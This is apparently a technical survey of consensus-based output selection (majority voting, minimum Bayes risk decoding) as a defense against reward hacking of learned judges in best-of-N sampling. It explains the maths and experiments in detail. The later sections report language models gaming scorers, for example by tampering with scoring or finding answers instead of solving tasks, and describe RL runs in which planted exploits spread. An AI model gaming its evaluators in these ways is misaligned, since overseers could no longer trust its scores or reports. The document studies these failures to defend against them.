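# Consensus-based output selection as a defense against exploiting a learned judge

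## What it means to exploit a learned judge

Consensus-based output selection takes several drafts that a language model has written for the same prompt and returns the one that agrees most with the others. It is of interest partly because the more common method, in which a second model scores the drafts and the highest-scoring one is kept, has a known weakness. As the number of drafts grows, it becomes more likely that the top draft ranks first because of a scoring error.

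The scoring model is a *learned judge*: a model trained or prompted to score outputs in place of people. Learned metrics that grade translations belong here, and so do language models that developers prompt to mark essays or code. Most of the evidence below concerns the *reward model*. To build one, developers show annotators two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they pick, and train a model to give the picked output the higher score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores $R$ to choices by

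$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

so only the difference between two scores carries meaning. A score of 3.1 means nothing by itself.

A judge built this way is a proxy for quality, and often a rough one, partly because people disagree. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al., 2023), which introduced a simulator of human feedback, found that a single annotator matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Its annotators also picked the longer output 62% of the time and favored outputs with lists 69% of the time, and a reward model can learn both preferences whether or not they track substance. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura et al., 2024) compared three public reward models with a more accurate one, which served as a *gold judge*, a more trusted scorer that stands in for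 true quality in an experiment. The rank correlations with the gold judge were between 0.32 and 0.40, where 1 would mean the same ordering of outputs and 0 no relation. Experimenters rely on gold judges because asking people about thousands of outputs per prompt costs too much.

*Exploiting the judge*, or *reward hacking*, means obtaining a high score without the quality that the score should measure. It can happen without any intent to game the judge. In the cases below, the model that drafts the outputs is unchanged, and the exploitation happens in the selection step.

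### Best-of-N and the winner's curse

That selection step is usually *best-of-N*. Draw $N$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for a prompt $x$, score each with the judge $R$, and return the highest:

$$y_{\text{BoN}}(x) = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; R(x,y)$$

Best-of-N requires no further training of the language model and works even when a developer can see only the model's outputs. In *AlpacaFarm*, human raters ranked best-of-1024 second only to reinforcement learning among the methods of learning from feedback they assessed. The problem with best-of-N is therefore worth fixing, because abandoning the method would give up real gains.

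Suppose a judge's score equals an output's true quality plus an unrelated error. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ outputs then tends to select one that is both good and overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

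How much of a high score should one believe? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, with variances $v_q$ and $v_e$, and let the judge report their sum. If an output scores $s$ points above the average score, its quality exceeds the average, in expectation, by

$$s \cdot \frac{v_q}{v_q + v_e}$$

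If the judge's error varies as much as quality does, an output that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average.

This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because expected quality still rises with the score. A larger $N$ still helps, but by less than the judge predicts. Quality falls as $N$ grows only if something goes wrong specifically among the top-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the judge learns that longer is better and keeps raising the score past the length at which extra text stops helping.

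For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a sharper account. Best-of-N succeeds when the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring wrong one, so the contest is between two maxima. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The largest of $n$ normal draws sits roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, which means that a wider spread eventually outweighs a higher average. When correct answers score better on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but wrong answers vary more ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$), the wrong side catches up at about $n^\star$ samples, where

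$$\sqrt{2\log n^\star} = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the judge's scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.4 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at around 23 samples. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.2 instead, the crossover moves to about 270,000 samples, far beyond ordinary use. The formula is a leading-order approximation and does not locate the exact peak in accuracy, but it shows how much the result depends on the upper tail of the scores. How often the judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one determines whether a second sample helps, but not what happens after five hundred.

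Real judges' scores seem to follow the dangerous pattern fairly often. Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

### The over-optimization curve

The standard picture of reward hacking, in which the judge's score keeps climbing while true quality peaks and then declines, comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. On most of those labels they trained weaker judges, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held back the rest for testing. Then they ran best-of-N with a weaker judge and scored the winners with the gold judge. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

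$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have drifted from what the language model ordinarily produces. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the eventual damage, so the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it held when they later checked it against a run up to $N = 60{,}000$. Their gold judge is also a model, though, and they acknowledge that the setup does not capture any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

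Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the *hacking threshold*. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the true reward and the selection method, expected quality changes direction at most once as $N$ grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An imperfect judge therefore doesn't always produce a rise and then a fall. Errors do harm when they favor some candidates over others. In a simple counterexample from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), adding the same constant to every score makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking or the selected output.

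One might hope simply to train a better judge. That helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-judge experiment at larger scale, with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, weaker judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and $N$ up to 8,192. They varied the number of training comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that each judge could deliver at any $N$. The peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Five hundred times as much data raises that quantity by about 40%. (For the smallest judge, plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness.)

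### Measured cases

An early measurement for best-of-$N$ comes from *AlpacaFarm*. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on simulated preferences after randomly flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, then tracked how often the selected output beat one from a reference model. With clean labels, the win rate kept rising as $N$ grew. With 25% of labels flipped, the smallest share tested that produced a fall, the win rate peaked at an $N$ of about 16 and then fell. Reward models trained on actual human choices produced the same rise and fall. Jinnai and colleagues cite the decline beyond $N = 16$ and equate the 25% noise level with the disagreement among real annotators.

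The judge may have been rewarding length. With reward models trained on human preferences, average output length rose from 278 characters without selection to 565 under best-of-16 and 680 under best-of-128. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the longer answers were more factually accurate.

That was in 2023, with a 7-billion-parameter model that is now very old. More recently, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect on questions with checkable answers, which removes the need for a gold judge. The experiments sampled from a small Llama 3.2 model and selected answers with a public reward model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% by $N = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a mix of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, so the judge was fairly reliably picking wrong answers. Accuracy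 on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two reward models released in 2025.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows the mechanism. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The response that the judge ranked first out of 1,000 looks careful because it sets up variables and numbers its steps, but it halves David's figure instead of Sarah's and gets 50. It also ignores the requested answer format. Yu and colleagues conclude that reward models can confuse verbosity with quality.

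The same thing happens outside text. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements, and developers have begun to run best-of-N on those movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 simulated manipulation tasks with safety constraints. Their judge was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a learned model, so they could score each chosen action again with the errors removed. In a task of placing a frying pan, with noise in the predicted object positions, increasing $N$ from 5 to 75 raised the judge's score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the error-free score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In a task of handing over a soda can, completion fell from five runs in ten to one in ten.

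These are the bad cases, picked after the results were in, with ten runs each. When all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error are pooled, going from one sample to 75 still raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an error-free judge. The larger loss was in safety. The share of runs that broke a constraint fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with an error-free judge, but only to 9.1% with the faulty ones. Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every action that the judge predicted to be unsafe, but this filter relied on the judge's own predictions, so it could not catch the judge's mistakes. Under position noise, the number of selected actions that passed the filter but broke a constraint grew from 95 at $N = 5$ to 161 at $N = 75$.

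*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports a worse result with a judge that was actually learned from preferences. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer for robot actions on 500 synthetic comparisons, and from $N = 16$ onward best-of-N did worse than executing a single noisy action. In related experiments, where a planner averages many candidate plans weighted by score, searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the judges agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels. According to their analysis, the quantity to watch is how much the judge's error varies across the available candidates, which held-out accuracy does not predict.

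### Choosing by agreement instead

Best-of-N scores each sample without comparing it to the others. *Consensus selection* takes the same $N$ samples and returns the one that agrees most with the rest, whether by a vote over final answers (self-consistency) or by average similarity between whole texts (minimum Bayes risk, or MBR, decoding). The case for it as a defense is that when the judge overrates an unusual feature of an output, that feature doesn't increase the output's agreement with the other samples, because most of them lack it. Jinnai and colleagues found that outputs with high average similarity lie near the center of the sample set, and they use agreement to limit the influence of the judge's score instead of replacing it. But if most samples contain the same error, selecting for agreement will favor it. The questions are therefore whether agreement resists exploitation and when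 it strengthens an error instead.

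## How to select an output by agreement

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how many outputs give the same answer. This suits questions with one definite final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for language models as *self-consistency*, and many later papers call it majority voting.

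### Counting final answers

A developer prompts the model to write out its reasoning and to finish with a set phrase, such as "The answer is 18". The developer then draws $N$ responses at random. (Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step, would give the same response every time.) A short program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each response and ignores the reasoning. The method returns whichever answer appears most often:

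$$a_{\text{SC}}(x) = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes. Despite the name "majority voting", the winner needs only more votes than any other answer.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding gave 40 because the response left out the second stop. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both got 25, the right answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistakes lead to a range of answers.

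With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its responses.

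Those models date from 2022, and voting now adds less on easy questions. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with newer models the gains level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. It recommends saving the method for problems that are hard for the model. Even in 2022, 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit.

How many votes are enough depends on how close the race is. A vote share is an estimate of the probability that the model gives that answer, as *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) points out, and the estimate improves with more samples. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that if $\Delta$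 is positive, voting returns the correct answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$N \ge \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

For 95% reliability, a lead of 30 percentage points requires about 67 samples, and a lead of 10 points requires about 600. Best-of-N needs only about 60 samples for a 10-point lead, because its bound has $\Delta$ in place of $\Delta^2$. But that figure assumes the judge gives its highest score only to the correct answer, so it doesn't apply to a judge that can be exploited.

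If $\Delta$ is negative, the model's most likely answer is wrong, and drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to be selected. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this on hard science questions. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that wrong answers match more often when a model's reasoning mode is on.

Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so a fixed $N$ wastes samples on easy questions. Adaptive versions draw a few responses at a time and stop early. According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), some stop when the answers agree enough or the leading answer has stopped changing, and others stop once a statistical test certifies that one answer has an absolute majority.

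### Comparing whole outputs

Voting doesn't work well for summaries, translations and essays, because two good outputs almost never match word for word and each would get one vote. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* instead gives partial credit for similarity. It uses a *utility function* $u(y, y')$, which measures how good the output $y$ would be if $y'$ were a correct reference answer. The function might count shared words or be a learned metric, in which case it is another learned judge.

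The procedure is to sample $N$ outputs, compare every output with every other one using $u$, average each output's results, and return the output with the highest average:

$$y_{\text{MBR}}(x) = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Each $y_j$ in the sum is a *pseudo-reference*, a sampled output that the method treats as correct. No single pseudo-reference has to be right, because the method averages over all of them. The method's name comes from Bayesian decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If loss is the negative of utility, the output with the highest average utility has the lowest estimated risk. Speech and language researchers took up the method in the 1990s and early 2000s.

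Self-consistency is a special case, as Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show. Let $\operatorname{ans}(y)$ be the final answer extracted from $y$, and choose

$$u(y_i, y_j) = \mathbb{1}[\operatorname{ans}(y_i) = \operatorname{ans}(y_j)]$$

The sum over $j$ is then the number of samples that share $y_i$'s answer, and dividing by $N$ gives that answer's share of the vote. The output with the highest average utility is therefore one with the most common answer.

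If the utility function gave credit only for identical texts, MBR decoding with enough samples would return the model's single most probable output. In a 2019 experiment with translation models by Stahlberg and Byrne, that output was often an empty string. With partial credit, a text can be selected because many similar texts exist, even if its exact wording is improbable.

Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe MBR decoding geometrically. They treat low utility as distance and observe that MBR decoding selects the *medoid*, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the others. It therefore rejects an output that is far from all the others, whether that output is unusually bad or unusually good.

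### A worked example

Suppose someone asks when a shop opens, and a model produces five responses:

- A: "The shop opens at nine."
- B: "The store opens at eight."
- C: "The shop opens by seven."
- D: "It opens daily at ten."
- E: "Ten is its opening time."

The first utility function is the share of words that two responses have in common. Each of the five responses has five words, so A and B, which share "the", "opens" and "at", get 3/5, or 0.6. The second utility function is 1 if two responses give the same time and 0 otherwise. The table shows the full matrix for word overlap, followed by the averages under both functions.

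| | A | B | C | D | E | Average word overlap | Average for same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (nine) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | **0.52** | 0.2 |
| B (eight) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| C (seven) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| D (ten) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | **0.4** |
| E (ten) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.24 | **0.4** |

Under word overlap A wins, and the user hears "nine", a time that no other response supports. A has the most typical phrasing, and word overlap rewards phrasing. Under the second function D and E tie for first place, and the answer is "ten" either way. E goes from last to joint first without any change in the samples. (The 1.0 that each response gets for matching itself doesn't affect the ranking, because every response gets it.)

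So "the output that agrees most with the others" is undefined until someone specifies what the outputs should agree about. In this example, a person can see that the time matters and the phrasing doesn't. A learned utility function has to make the same distinction, and it may miss differences that matter, for example in numbers and names.

### Choosing the samples

MBR decoding usually needs more samples than voting, and each additional sample helps less. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) translated English into German with a small translation model. They kept the number of candidates at 256 and compared them with 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references. The utility function was chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. They also scored the winners with COMET, a learned translation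 metric.

| Pseudo-references | chrF of selected translations | COMET of selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| none (baseline without MBR) | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 73.6 |
| 32 | 52.2 | 75.4 |
| 256 | 52.5 | 75.7 |

With 4 pseudo-references, the method scored worse on COMET than no selection. Increasing the number from 4 to 32 brought most of the improvement, and going from 32 to 256 added 0.3 points on each metric.

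How a developer draws the samples also matters. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and extends the most probable ones, yields outputs that agree largely because they are near-copies of each other. When Wang and colleagues chose answers by vote among 10 outputs from a 20-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of algebra questions was 21.2% with beam search and 25.3% with random sampling. Sampling directly from the model's own probabilities, known as ancestral sampling, gives an unbiased picture of what the model tends to produce, but it also lets in some very unlikely tokens. Epsilon sampling removes every token whose probability is below a small threshold, and Bertsch and colleagues cite a comparison in which it beat the alternatives in automatic and human evaluations of translation.

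The candidates and the pseudo-references can be different texts. Pseudo-references should cover everything the model might reasonably produce, including weaker outputs, because they represent its distribution. Candidates should be good, because one of them will be the output. Bertsch and colleagues therefore drew pseudo-references for news summaries by ancestral sampling and drew candidates at a lower *temperature*, a setting that favors probable tokens. With BEER, a metric built for translation, as the utility function, their method scored 46.3 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 44.0 for greedy decoding. An earlier study with the same summarization model, data and metric had found MBR decoding worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the candidates, since the earlier study had reused its pseudo-references as candidates and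 added outputs from other decoding methods.

In ordinary MBR decoding, a text sampled twice counts twice as a pseudo-reference, and removing the copies would discard information about how likely the text is. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) proposes removing them and weighting each distinct text by the probability that the model assigns to it. In the paper's illustration, five samples contain three distinct sentences, which appear twice, twice and once. Counting gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But the model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which scale to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the second sentence appeared twice by chance. With these weights, Jinnai and colleagues needed roughly half as many samples to approximate the model's distribution equally well.

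That advantage seems to fade when samples are plentiful. In Soetedjo and colleagues' experiment with 256 samples, weighting by probability changed the chrF and COMET scores by less than 0.1 when each metric was the utility function. The weighting also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and those probabilities tend to be higher for short texts unless the developer corrects for length.

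### The cost of comparing every pair

If generating a sample takes time $G$ and one comparison takes time $U$, MBR decoding takes time proportional to

$$N \cdot G + N^2 \cdot U$$

With 256 samples there are 65,536 comparisons, whereas best-of-N would need 256 scores from the judge and voting would need no model calls beyond the samples themselves. When the utility function is a neural network, the comparisons usually take longer than writing the outputs. Jinnai and Ariu describe several ways to cut the cost:

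- **Fewer pseudo-references.** Comparing 256 candidates with 32 pseudo-references takes 8,192 comparisons, an eightfold saving. In the German translation experiment above, it cost 0.3 points of chrF.
- **A cheap first round.** A fast measure such as word overlap narrows the field, and the expensive metric compares only the outputs that remain. Good outputs that the fast measure dislikes are lost.
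- **Averaging the pseudo-references.** Some metrics convert each text into a list of numbers before comparing. A developer can average those lists over all pseudo-references and compare each candidate with the average once, so the cost grows with $N$ instead of $N^2$. This fails for metrics that have to read both texts together.
- **Early elimination.** The algorithm compares all candidates with a few pseudo-references, drops the weak ones, and spends the remaining comparisons on the rest.

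Jinnai and Ariu's own method is of the last kind. It drops the worse half of the candidates in each round and lets the user set the total number of comparisons beforehand. It ran roughly 4 to 8 times faster than full MBR decoding with a marginal loss of quality, and it did about as well as an earlier elimination method whose settings they had tuned on the test data. Their mathematical guarantee covers only a variant that discards earlier comparisons after each round, and they expect that variant to be less accurate than the version they tested.

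Sometimes the pairwise search is unnecessary. If the output is a number and the loss is squared error, the best answer is the mean of the sampled numbers, which takes one pass to compute. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) extends this idea to other structured answers. Unlike a selected text, the computed answer need not be one of the samples, so it can be better than all of them.

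### What more samples can and cannot fix

Ideally, MBR decoding would compare each candidate with answers that good human writers would give. Those answers aren't available for a new prompt, so the method approximates the human distribution of answers with the language model's distribution, and approximates the model's distribution with $N$ samples. More compute improves only the second approximation, by allowing a larger $N$.

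Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put bounds on the resulting loss. Let $u_h(y)$ be the average utility of $y$ when compared with human answers, $y^*$ the output that maximizes it, and $\hat{y}$ the output that MBR decoding returns. The loss, or *regret*, is the difference in $u_h$ between them. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

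$$u_h(y^*) - u_h(\hat{y}) \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{N} + 2W$$

The two terms with $N$ in the denominator come from sampling. The one that shrinks more slowly is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In the last term, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which doesn't depend on $N$. It measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

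This bound still assumes that the utility function is the right one. Ichihara and colleagues consider a flawed substitute, which adds a term $2d\,\alpha_{\text{err}}$ to the bound, where $\alpha_{\text{err}}$ measures how far the substitute's representation of a text can be from the true one. (The printed definition compares representations of different texts, but the proof needs only the distance for the same text.) More samples don't shrink this term and can enlarge it, because $\alpha_{\text{err}}$ is the worst case among the sampled outputs. A larger sample is more likely to include a text that the substitute badly misrepresents, and best-of-N has the same problem with its judge.

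Soetedjo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. When they used COMET as the utility function, the selected translations scored between 7 and 8 points higher on COMET but lower on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The BLEU deficit shrank from 1.3 points with 4 pseudo-references to 0.7 with 32 and 0.5 with 256. Because BLEU is itself a crude measure of quality, these results illustrate the bound but don't test it.

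The theorem requires that the utility of two texts be the inner product of two lists of $d$ numbers, one list per text. According to Ichihara and colleagues, BERTScore, a metric that compares texts through a neural network's internal representations, meets this requirement, but COMET and MetricX, two of the leading learned metrics for translation, do not. The theorem also assumes that the same texts serve as candidates and pseudo-references, which isn't always the best practice. The version with the flawed utility function also assumes that the language model simply reproduces a finite collection of human answers.

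The bound is also loose. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so regret cannot exceed 1, but for lists of 768 numbers, a common size, and 256 samples, the middle term of the bound is about 10. It drops below 1 only after about 2,570 samples. Ichihara and colleagues used $d = 4$ in their simulations, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved the bounds tight. The result is useful for showing which errors shrink with sampling and which don't, though one would expect the same without the theorem.

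### Sampling from several models

One way to work on the gap between model and human answers is to stop relying on a single model. Training on limited data doesn't pin down a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, and many settings would fit the data about equally well. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, average over a range of plausible weights. If $q$ is a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the model with those weights, they look for

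$$\underset{y}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\sum_{y'} p_\theta(y' \mid x)\, u(y, y')\right]$$

In practice, the method draws a handful of models, usually four, and samples outputs from each. It then either pools all the outputs and compares every pair, or compares outputs only within each model's own set and adds up the results for any output that several models produced. With 20 outputs from each of four models, pooling takes 6,400 comparisons and comparing within each set takes 1,600.

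The plausible models can come from one training run or from several independent runs. The single-run method learns how far each weight could move without making the model worse, and it adds almost no computation. Using several runs multiplies the computation needed for training. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to translate English into German, pooling raised BLEU from 19.7 for a single model to 20.9 with four models from one run, and to 21.2 with four independent runs. Daheim and colleagues kept the number of comparisons equal, so extra computation during selection doesn't explain the gain.

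Using several models didn't always help. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, a single model trained in the ordinary way had a slightly higher word-overlap score than any of the ensembles. In translation with models trained from scratch, four models from one run did no better than a single model given the same number of comparisons (24.31 against 24.30 BLEU), while models from four independent runs reached 24.70. The improvement tended to be larger when the models' outputs differed more, presumably because models that make the same mistakes add little information.

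Developers can also pool outputs from unrelated language models, because the method needs only samples. Three such models together scored 29.1 BLEU on a German-to-English task, compared with an average of 24.6 for a single model, but the pool had three times as many outputs and nine times as many comparisons. Pooling does not correct the utility function, which was BERTScore or BLEU throughout Daheim and colleagues' work. Whatever those metrics miss in one model's outputs also goes undetected in the pool.

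The level of agreement can also indicate how likely the selected output is to be correct. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples backing the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. Daheim and colleagues similarly used average utility to decide when a system should decline to answer and pass the input to a person. With random sampling, this worked even for a single model, and ensembles did better. When the outputs came from beam search instead, a single model's average utility was useless for this decision.

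## When agreement blocks an exploit and when it does not

Consensus selection works as a defense if three premises hold:

1. Exploits are rare among the samples for a given prompt.
2. Exploits differ from the ordinary outputs.
3. The measure of agreement registers that difference.

An exploit then gets little support from the other samples, so it loses even if a judge would have scored it highly. Any one of the three premises can fail on its own.

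### The arithmetic of a rare exploit

Suppose that 1% of the outputs a model writes for some prompt contain a feature that makes the judge rank them above everything else. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the samples include at least one, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

That is 15% at $N=16$, 72% at $N=128$ and 99.4% at $N=512$. Yano and colleagues prove more generally that if wrong answers dominate the upper tail of the judge's scores, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to zero as $N$ grows.

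We can instead choose the answer by a vote among the same samples. We assume that the exploits all end in the same wrong answer, that 60% of the other outputs are correct, and that the remaining wrong answers are scattered. Out of 16 votes, the correct answer then gets about 9.5 on average and the exploit gets 0.16. The table gives the probability that each method returns the exploit as the exploit's share of the samples rises, with ties broken at random.

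| Share of samples with the exploit | Best-of-N, N = 16 | Best-of-N, N = 128 | Vote, N = 16 | Vote, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 72% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 29% | 5% |
| 45% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% | 94% |

The vote changes sides when the exploit becomes the most common answer. If a fraction $c$ of the ordinary outputs is correct, that happens when the exploit's share passes

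$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

which is 37.5% for $c = 0.6$. Drawing more samples helps the vote below that share and hurts it above.

### How rare exploits are

Crude exploits are rare in the responses of a model not trained against the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched for 14 families of empty or formulaic replies that language-model judges sometimes accept as correct answers. They found 19 such replies among 174,760 responses from a small Qwen model, or about 1 in 9,200. At that rate, with best-of-128, the 128 samples would include one on only 1.4% of prompts.

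So replies of this kind probably don't explain the losses Yu and colleagues measured on grade-school math. A likelier cause is ordinary wrong answers written in a style the judge overrates. A vote handles these well as long as no single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Training against the judge can make an exploit common. Lyu and colleagues planted the 14 patterns in a model's fine-tuning data, each at 0.3% to 4% of the examples, and then ran reinforcement learning with the judge as the only source of reward. An exploit spread in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. The first pattern to spread was always the one with the highest product of how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in only 6 of the 12 cases. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, which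 together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, an exploit spread every time. A successful pattern can fill most of the model's responses, which leaves few samples without the exploit for a vote or an MBR comparison to select. When Lyu and colleagues planted nothing, no exploit spread within 300 training steps. Their experiments therefore show how an exploit grows from a small share, but provide less evidence about how often a model would reach that share unaided.

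For more capable models, the available exploit rates mostly come from tasks scored by a program, where an exploit means tampering with the scoring or finding the answer somewhere instead of solving the task. These rates don't carry over directly to learned judges, but they show how much exploit frequency can vary. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found exploits in every frontier model it tested and a substantially higher rate after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

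Consensus selection compares samples for one prompt, so an exploit rate averaged over many tasks can be misleading. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 exploited the scorer in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on a single task from another set. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* likewise reports ten exploits in ten runs on one task, and three in ten after a change to the instructions. Agreement would filter out nearly all the exploits if they made up 0.7% of the samples for a prompt, but it can't help when every sample is an exploit, because there is no other output to select.

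Two conditions that make exploits common on a task are a faulty scorer and high difficulty. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) screened 14 models on coding problems with defective checkers, and eight passed its threshold of an 8% exploit rate. With correct checkers, the rates were close to zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that exploit attempts concentrate on the hardest problems.

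An exploit also needs a smaller share of the outputs to win the vote when problems are hard. The untrained model was right 16.6% of the time on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, which lowers the threshold given by the formula above from 37.5% to about 14%. Hard problems weaken the defense because exploits are more frequent and need fewer votes.

### Exploits that resemble other samples

Agreement can reject a stray bracket when most of the samples are worked solutions, because the bracket looks nothing like them. However, most of what judges overrate, such as length and lists, also appears in good answers. If most of the samples for a prompt are long and full of lists, agreement doesn't penalize an output for having those features. It can still reject a sample that is much longer than the rest, but not padding that all the samples share, which may come from training the model with a similar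 judge.

Likewise, in the laundry problem described earlier, a vote discards the wrong answer the judge scores highest only if few other samples make the same mistake. That condition may not hold, since Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when a model's reasoning mode is on.

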